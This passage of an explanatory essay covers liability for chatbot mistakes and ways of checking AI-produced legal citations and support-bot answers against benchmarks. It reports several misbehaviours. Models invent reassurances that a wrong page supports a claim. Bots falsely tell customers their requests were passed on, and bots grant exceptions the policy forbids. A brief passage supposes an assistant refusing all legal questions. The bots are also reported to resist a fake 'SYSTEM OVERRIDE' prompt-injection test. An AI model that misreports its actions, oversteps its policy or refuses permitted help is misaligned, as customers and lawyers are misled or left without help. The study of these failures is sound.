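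A large company can write these terms in its own favour. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. But a contract generally binds only the parties to it. The shop's customers never agreed to the developer's terms, so a disclaimer in those terms does not reduce what the shop owes them.

### Insurance

The shop's business insurance may not pay, because insurers have begun to exclude AI. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that standard clauses removing generative AI from general liability cover have been available to American insurers since January 2026. ISO, which drafts standard wording for the industry, wrote the clauses, and each insurer decides whether to add them.

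General liability insurance mainly covers injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation. The new clauses therefore matter more to a company whose bot defames someone than to one whose bot invents a refund rule. Customers' financial losses fit better under errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services. Many of those policies do not mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that the omission could lead to disputed claims.

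Broad AI exclusions could also cause disputes. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot about the returns policy and emails its false answer to a customer under her own name. The insurer could attribute the loss to AI, while the shop could attribute it to the employee's failure to check the answer. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, expects broad exclusions to cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

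Insurers also have few past claims to use in setting prices. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that deploy AI barely appear. This is only weak evidence that their bots do little harm, because a customer who loses $50 seldom sues or makes the news.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. GARP, an association of risk managers, describes two products from Armilla, a start-up that has worked with the insurance market Lloyd's of London. One guarantees the performance of an AI vendor's product, and the other covers liability from deploying AI.

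The shop has little reason to insure against a steady loss of $25,000 a year, because the insurer would charge at least that much plus its own costs. Insurance would be more useful against a faulty update that misled 20,000 customers in a weekend, which would cost $1 million at $50 each. But if many companies used the same model, one faulty update could produce claims from all of them at once, so insurers would find the risk harder to spread than the risk of house fires in different towns.

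### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

One economic test puts the loss on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost, to give that party a reason to prevent it. Suppose the shop can buy a control for $10,000 a year that halves the number of invented policies, and a second at the same price that halves the remainder. A customer can check an answer against the written policy in $1 worth of time. The table assumes that these checks catch every invented policy.

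| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| The shop buys one control | $10,000 | $12,500 | $22,500 |
| The shop buys both controls | $20,000 | $6,250 | $26,250 |
| Every customer checks | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

Only the first control is worth buying. Having every customer check costs four times the loss it prevents, because a check costs $1 and the average answer costs its reader 25 cents. At this error rate, it makes sense for a customer to check an answer only when she has more than $200 at stake.

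If customers bear the loss, the shop saves $10,000 by doing without the control. No customer would buy the control herself, since it would save her only 12.5 cents on average. If the shop bears the loss, the control saves it at least as much as it costs.

That reasoning assumes every customer claims. If only one in ten does, the shop pays out $2,500 a year and the control would save it $1,250, so leaving the bot as it is would be cheaper. The true share could be even lower, since invented refusals often go unnoticed. Fines from a regulator can make up for the missing claims, which is an economic argument for the British and Utah penalties.

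The developer may be able to prevent some errors more cheaply than the shop. If a $100,000 improvement to the model halved the number of made-up answers at 100 shops like this one, it would prevent $1.25 million in losses. But the developer can do little if a shop gives its bot last year's returns policy.

A customer usually can't tell whether the shop or the model's developer caused the error, so the simplest arrangement is for the shop to pay her and then recover the money from the developer if the model caused it. This works less well when a small shop has to accept a large developer's standard terms, because those terms can leave the shop with losses that only the developer could have prevented.

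### Should a company answer for its bot as it would for an employee?

Schneier and Sanders also want the deployer to pay, but their reason is that AI agents "are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". A company is liable for mistakes in summaries its human writers produce, so excusing the same mistakes by a bot would reward the company for replacing the writers. Tech Policy Press' *AI companies should be liable for the illegal conduct of AI chatbots* similarly proposes that companies that provide chatbots be liable for any advice that would make a human adviser liable.

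Comparing the chatbot with a person leaves open how much care is enough. An employee who made up a refund policy would almost certainly have been careless. If courts judged every chatbot answer that way, the shop would pay for nearly every invented answer, even after buying the worthwhile control. The UK taskforce suggests looking instead for carelessness in how the company designed, tested and deployed the system. On that approach, a shop with the control might owe nothing, leaving 250 customers to bear the remaining $12,500.

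Both approaches give the shop a reason to buy the first control, if customers claim. They differ over who pays for errors not worth preventing. A good argument for making the shop pay for these too is that it benefits from using the bot and can spread the cost at 12.5 cents an answer, while each unlucky customer loses $50.

The Hangzhou court's fear that strict liability would burden developers and slow innovation seems exaggerated in the shop's case. Paying for the control and all the remaining losses would cost 22.5 cents an answer. The shop will keep the bot if it saves more than that compared with human staff. Otherwise, customers have in effect been subsidising it. Schneier and Sanders accept that liability could make some uses of AI unprofitable, including AI lawyers and doctors.

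The court's concern is more persuasive for general-purpose assistants, which were the subject of its case. A developer may earn almost nothing from an answer about eviction law that causes someone to lose her home, and it often can't tell how much is at stake for the person asking. It might respond to strict liability by having its assistant refuse all legal questions, which would mainly hurt people who can't afford a lawyer.

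### Sharing the loss with people who ignore warnings

Courts can divide the loss when a customer has also been careless. Under the English rule of contributory negligence, a court reduces the damages according to the claimant's share of the blame. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce saw no reason in principle why this rule should not apply to someone who ignores an AI system's warnings, but added that contributory negligence is "never a complete defence". A customer held 20% responsible for her $50 loss would still recover $40. The law firm Mills & Reeve points out that courts are less likely to find people careless when they use AI outside business.

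A claim for negligent misrepresentation can fail completely if the customer's reliance was unreasonable. When both sides could easily have prevented the loss, reducing her damages is fairer than rejecting her claim.

How much a warning should count depends on how well it identifies false answers. Suppose the shop's bot marks 2,000 of its 100,000 answers as doubtful, and these include 400 of the 500 invented policies. One in five marked answers is then false, so a customer who ignores the mark loses $10 on average, while checking costs $1. It would be reasonable for a customer who ignored such a mark to bear part of her loss.

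A notice under every answer saying that AI can make mistakes leaves the average loss at 25 cents, so it gives the customer no good reason to check the answer to a $50 question. If courts reduced her damages because of the notice, the shop would save money even though the notice prevents almost no losses. The shop might also try to shift the blame by marking every answer as doubtful, but courts could treat that as another general notice.

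A lawyer should bear more of the loss even without a specific warning, because looking up a case usually takes a few minutes and a fabricated one can cost the client far more than $200.

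## What catches an invented authority before someone relies on it?

A person checking a citation can ask, in order, whether the source exists, whether its name and location match the citation, whether the quotation is exact, and whether the source supports the claim and is still in force. The early checks take seconds and expose outright fabrications, but the later ones require reading, and software does them much less reliably.

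| Check | Cost | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Seconds with a free lookup tool | Anything wrong with a real case |
| Do name and location match? | A few seconds more | False quotations and misstated holdings |
| Is the quotation exact? | A text search, if the full text is available | False paraphrases, and accurate quotations taken out of context |
| Does the source support the claim? | Minutes or hours of reading | Rules that have since changed |
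| Is it still in force? | A search for later amendments and rulings, often in a paid database | Mistakes in applying the rule |

### Looking up a case

Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener, has offered a free citation lookup tool since 2024. The tool accepts about fifty pages of text at a time, extracts the citations and compares them with nearly ten million in its database (Lissner, 2024, *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*). For each valid citation, it returns the matching opinion, so the user can compare the case names as well.

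Looking up an authority by its cited location is safer than looking it up by name. In the Nippon Life dispute, a search for *Carr v. Gateway* would have turned up a real Illinois case.

Other tools are cheap too. Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* lists one that checks up to 50,000 characters for free and another that charges from $19.99 per document. But the cheaper tools have gaps. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a checker that rejected a valid citation because the document had "U.S. Dep't of Justice" where the database had "United States Department of Justice". It did not check statutes or regulations, so it would have missed the non-existent "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act".

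A failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is invented. In tests by Liu and colleagues, CourtListener's lookup found no match for 132 correct citations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as errors, while OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, partly because it searched other sources, such as opinions that cited the same case.

Statutes raise the same problem. Ovcharov concludes that looking up a provision can't show whether it was invented, repealed or missing from the index. In his Ukrainian data, the register had to contain about 54 million citation records before every model's score came within two percentage points of its final level.

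### Reading what the source contains

Ordinary software can search an opinion for a quoted sentence, but language models often fail at this simple comparison. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations a passage of legal text and the page it cited, and asked whether the page supported the claim. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when he had replaced the citation with one to an unrelated case, but when he had changed only the page number, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs.

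In one example, a passage quoted a rule that courts must read a company's statements in context, and Verma substituted a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the page and explained that it "explicitly says" what the passage claimed. GPT-5 invented a similar explanation for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, which could reassure a lawyer who doesn't open the page. Where the passage contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page in 92% of GPT-5's misses, so a plain text search would have caught them.

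In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested how well models detect false claims about what a court decided, a more serious error than citing the wrong page. They gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about those decisions. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% of the claims correctly.

On average, the models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the claims that the opinion contradicted, but 15.4% of those it did not address. A single passage can reveal a contradiction, but confirming that a point is missing requires checking the whole opinion. Models also filled gaps from general knowledge. For example, many accepted a claim that a case was about leaving the scene of an accident, although the opinion gave only the section number of that offence. A lawyer might accept that claim too, so some of these errors are harmless.

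### Checking whether the law has changed

Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts with the law as it stood in September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited provision had since been amended or repealed. Anyone who takes a rule from an old decision therefore has to look up the provision again. The current text doesn't always apply, though, because a dispute about a death in 2014 may depend on the law of 2014.

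Automatic checkers have barely begun to test whether a cited authority is still good law. Akarajaradwong's team examined 53 legal benchmarks and found none that graded models on using the right version of the law. CourtListener does not show whether a later court has overruled a case, so a citation to an overruled case can pass every free check.

### How well do automatic checkers work?

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether AI agents can combine these checks. It contains 1,300 short excerpts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are wrong. Most excerpts come from real appellate briefs in which the researchers planted errors, and 300 are case summaries written by language models. The researchers tested the agents on 390 excerpts and let them search CourtListener and the web.

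Recall is the share of errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a checker scores well only if both are high. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran here on the Opus 4.8 model.

| | GPT-5 without search | GPT-5 with search | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 58.2% | 84.4% | 62.8% |
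| Precision | 36.9% | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 45.2% | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Average steps or tool calls per excerpt | None | 15.3 | 15.4 |

With search, GPT-5 found every non-existent case and every mismatched name, 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. It reached its 30-step limit in 29.5% of the excerpts. Half of the excerpts had at most two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000. Stronger models have come out since, so current checkers may do better.

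### Why false alarms multiply

About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark are wrong, far more than in most filings. If a share *q* of citations is wrong, and a checker has recall *r* and wrongly flags a share *f* of correct citations, its precision is

*rq* / (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

The published results imply that GPT-5 with search wrongly flagged about 40% of correct citations and Claude Code about 6%. These are rough estimates, because the researchers counted flagged passages rather than citations, and one citation can produce several flags. The table applies these rates to a filing with 100 citations, two of them wrong.

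| | GPT-5 with search | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations caught, on average | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| False alarms | 39 | 6 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4% | 17% |

A lawyer who follows up 41 flags has done much of the work of checking all 100 citations. With Claude Code she would follow up only about eight, but each wrong citation would have a 37% chance of going unflagged. Either tool makes sense as a second check after she has read the cases, but not as a substitute for reading them.

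Verma measured how often models reject valid citations. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 4.1% of them and GPT-4o-mini rejected 43.7%. Opus 4.6 also caught the fewest citations to the wrong page. When told to verify that the cited page contained the support, all the models caught more errors but rejected more valid citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rejection rate for valid citations rose from 11.9% to 36.4%.

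The opposing lawyer is often the last person who can catch an invented case before a judge reads it. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, which Black describes, an appeals judge criticised a lawyer for not telling the court about the other side's false citations.

### Who can get at the sources?

American court opinions are in the public domain, but reading them can be expensive. Liu and colleagues note that the federal courts' system charges by the page and that commercial databases often charge up to $100 per query. Official page numbers come from commercial publishers, and free copies of opinions often lack them. In their tests, 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which helps explain why every checker did badly at checking page numbers.

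These gaps hurt self-represented litigants most. A law firm that can't find a case on CourtListener can try Westlaw, but someone without a subscription can't tell whether the case is invented or just missing from the database. Liu and colleagues warn that these litigants may stop using AI altogether if courts keep raising penalties without making citations easier to check.

Canada has a free national database, CanLII, which is generally complete for decisions since 2001, so an Ontario tribunal could say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Princeton CITP's research summary, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, urges courts to consider free access to all law reports and official versions of opinions.

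That would make failed lookups far more informative and wrong pages easier to catch. It would help less with misstated holdings, because someone would still have to read the case to notice them. It also wouldn't make people search, as the many Canadian decisions on fake cases show.

### Getting a model to decline

A research tool could avoid many of these errors by citing nothing when it finds no suitable authority. Demir tested whether models do this, using an existing set of 5,314 multiple-choice questions. Each question is a passage from a court opinion that cites a case, with the description of that case's holding (the legal point it decided) removed. The model must choose the missing holding from five candidates.

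Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings was right. In 1,670 questions he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. He compared six ordinary language models with four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Declined when one was right |
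|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Jev (a decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Giving models the option to decline was not enough for most of them. Jev did the most to avoid wrong holdings, but it also declined about one in four questions it could have answered.

A probability lets the user decide how cautious the tool should be. Suppose a wrong citation is as bad as *k* manual checks. Citing a case with probability *p* of being right is then, on average, as bad as (1 − *p*)*k* manual checks, so the tool should cite only when *p* is above 1 − 1/*k*. If a wrong citation is as bad as ten manual checks, the threshold is 90%. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning about nine in ten answers given a 90% probability are right.

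Using two models also helped. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider, a decision model from Perplexity, chose the same one, and sent the rest to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, and the extra model added about 1% to the cost. Needless reviews, where the right holding had been available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. By these figures, the second model is worth using if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a needless review, as *Mata* suggests it does.

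The test used fairly cheap models on low reasoning settings, and multiple-choice questions are easier to control than a free-form brief. A drafting tool could copy the design by first searching a database, then having the model choose only from the cases found or "none of these".

### Support bots that stay within the policy

A company's bot needs far fewer sources than a lawyer does, because the company can give it one approved set of policies. A carefully designed bot would retrieve the current clause and quote it in the answer, and ordinary software would check that the quotation matches the policy word for word. If no clause covers the question, the bot would transfer the customer to an employee.

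The word-for-word check stops an invented clause but not a misapplied one. A bot could accurately quote the 30-day rule for ordinary purchases to a customer who wants to return a personalised mug. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) uses a stricter standard to audit tests of support bots. It counts any step as an "invented act" unless the policy states or necessarily implies it. If the policy charges $50 for extra baggage, the bot may quote that price, but it may not offer a discount that the policy does not mention.

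Bots often fail when the policy has a gap. In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models each build support bots from a fictional company's documents. When the researchers deleted decisive clauses from two rules, the bots' success rate fell by a median of 15 percentage points. One deleted clause named the team responsible for exporting audit logs, so the bots should have left the team blank or asked a person. Bots from six of the seven builders failed every such request. They sent the requests to a team that appeared only in a retired note, and told customers they had done so.

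Another part of the study tested support bots built for a fictional airline. None paid out when a message contained a fake "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" command, but roughly nine in ten paid ineligible customers who just asked politely for an exception, even when the bot had the rule that forbade it. Most of the few that refused were bots that worked through a checklist of conditions before making any payment. Every bot ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so other models may behave differently, and the researchers ran each combination only once.

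A company can use ordinary software to block any refund or discount outside set limits, but that doesn't stop the bot from promising one. In the British dispute over an 80% discount, the shop's system rejected the code, but the customer already had the promise in writing. The company therefore also has to check what the bot says.

Old policies also need attention. In Devanathan's airline tests, bots that searched the original policy documents did 11 to 13 percentage points worse on changed rules than on new ones. The gap was only 3 to 7 points for bots that used condensed notes, which their builders rewrote each time the policies changed.

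Support bots can fail even when they have the right documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested bank support bots on about 700 documents, using models from before March 2026. The best bot completed 25.5% of the tasks, and the best result was still only 39.7% when the necessary documents were supplied. The tasks took nine or ten actions on average, so most of the failures may not have involved an invented policy.

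*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports that training a support bot with rewards for following a rulebook lowered its hallucination rate, but its answers matched the intended response less often. The older alternative is a fixed script. *Beyond IVR* (2026) notes that automated phone menus enforce a company's rules but frustrate callers. A shop could use fixed text for refunds and deadlines and let the model handle the rest. Someone would still have to check the fixed text, because Air Canada's false sentence probably came from a script.

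Any handover the chatbot claims to have made must also be real. In one scenario in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer demands a full refund that the contract does not allow. A reply fails if it promises the refund or if it claims the bot has passed the request to someone when it has no way to do so. A customer who believes that claim may miss the real deadline while waiting for an answer.

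### Warnings and source links

A link makes an answer easier to check, but only for someone who opens it, and participants in Ding's experiment rarely checked. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page that contradicted its answer. If it had shown the relevant sentence from that page beside its answer, Moffatt could have seen the contradiction without clicking. Links are more useful to a lawyer, who has a duty to open them, and to an employee who reviews a sample of the company's chatbot conversations.

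A first-time litigant may learn something new from a general notice that AI makes mistakes, but she still has to work out which of her 20 citations is false. A specific warning, such as "We could not find this case in CourtListener", shows her which case to look up. But if such warnings are usually wrong, as 39 of GPT-5's 41 flags would be in the example above, they mostly shift work to the reader.

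A warning's usefulness also depends on whether the reader can act on it. A lawyer can look up a doubtful case in Westlaw, but a customer can't check a policy that the company hasn't published. If the company's software can detect that no clause covers her question, passing it to an employee takes a few minutes of staff time. A warning would leave her with an answer that may be false.
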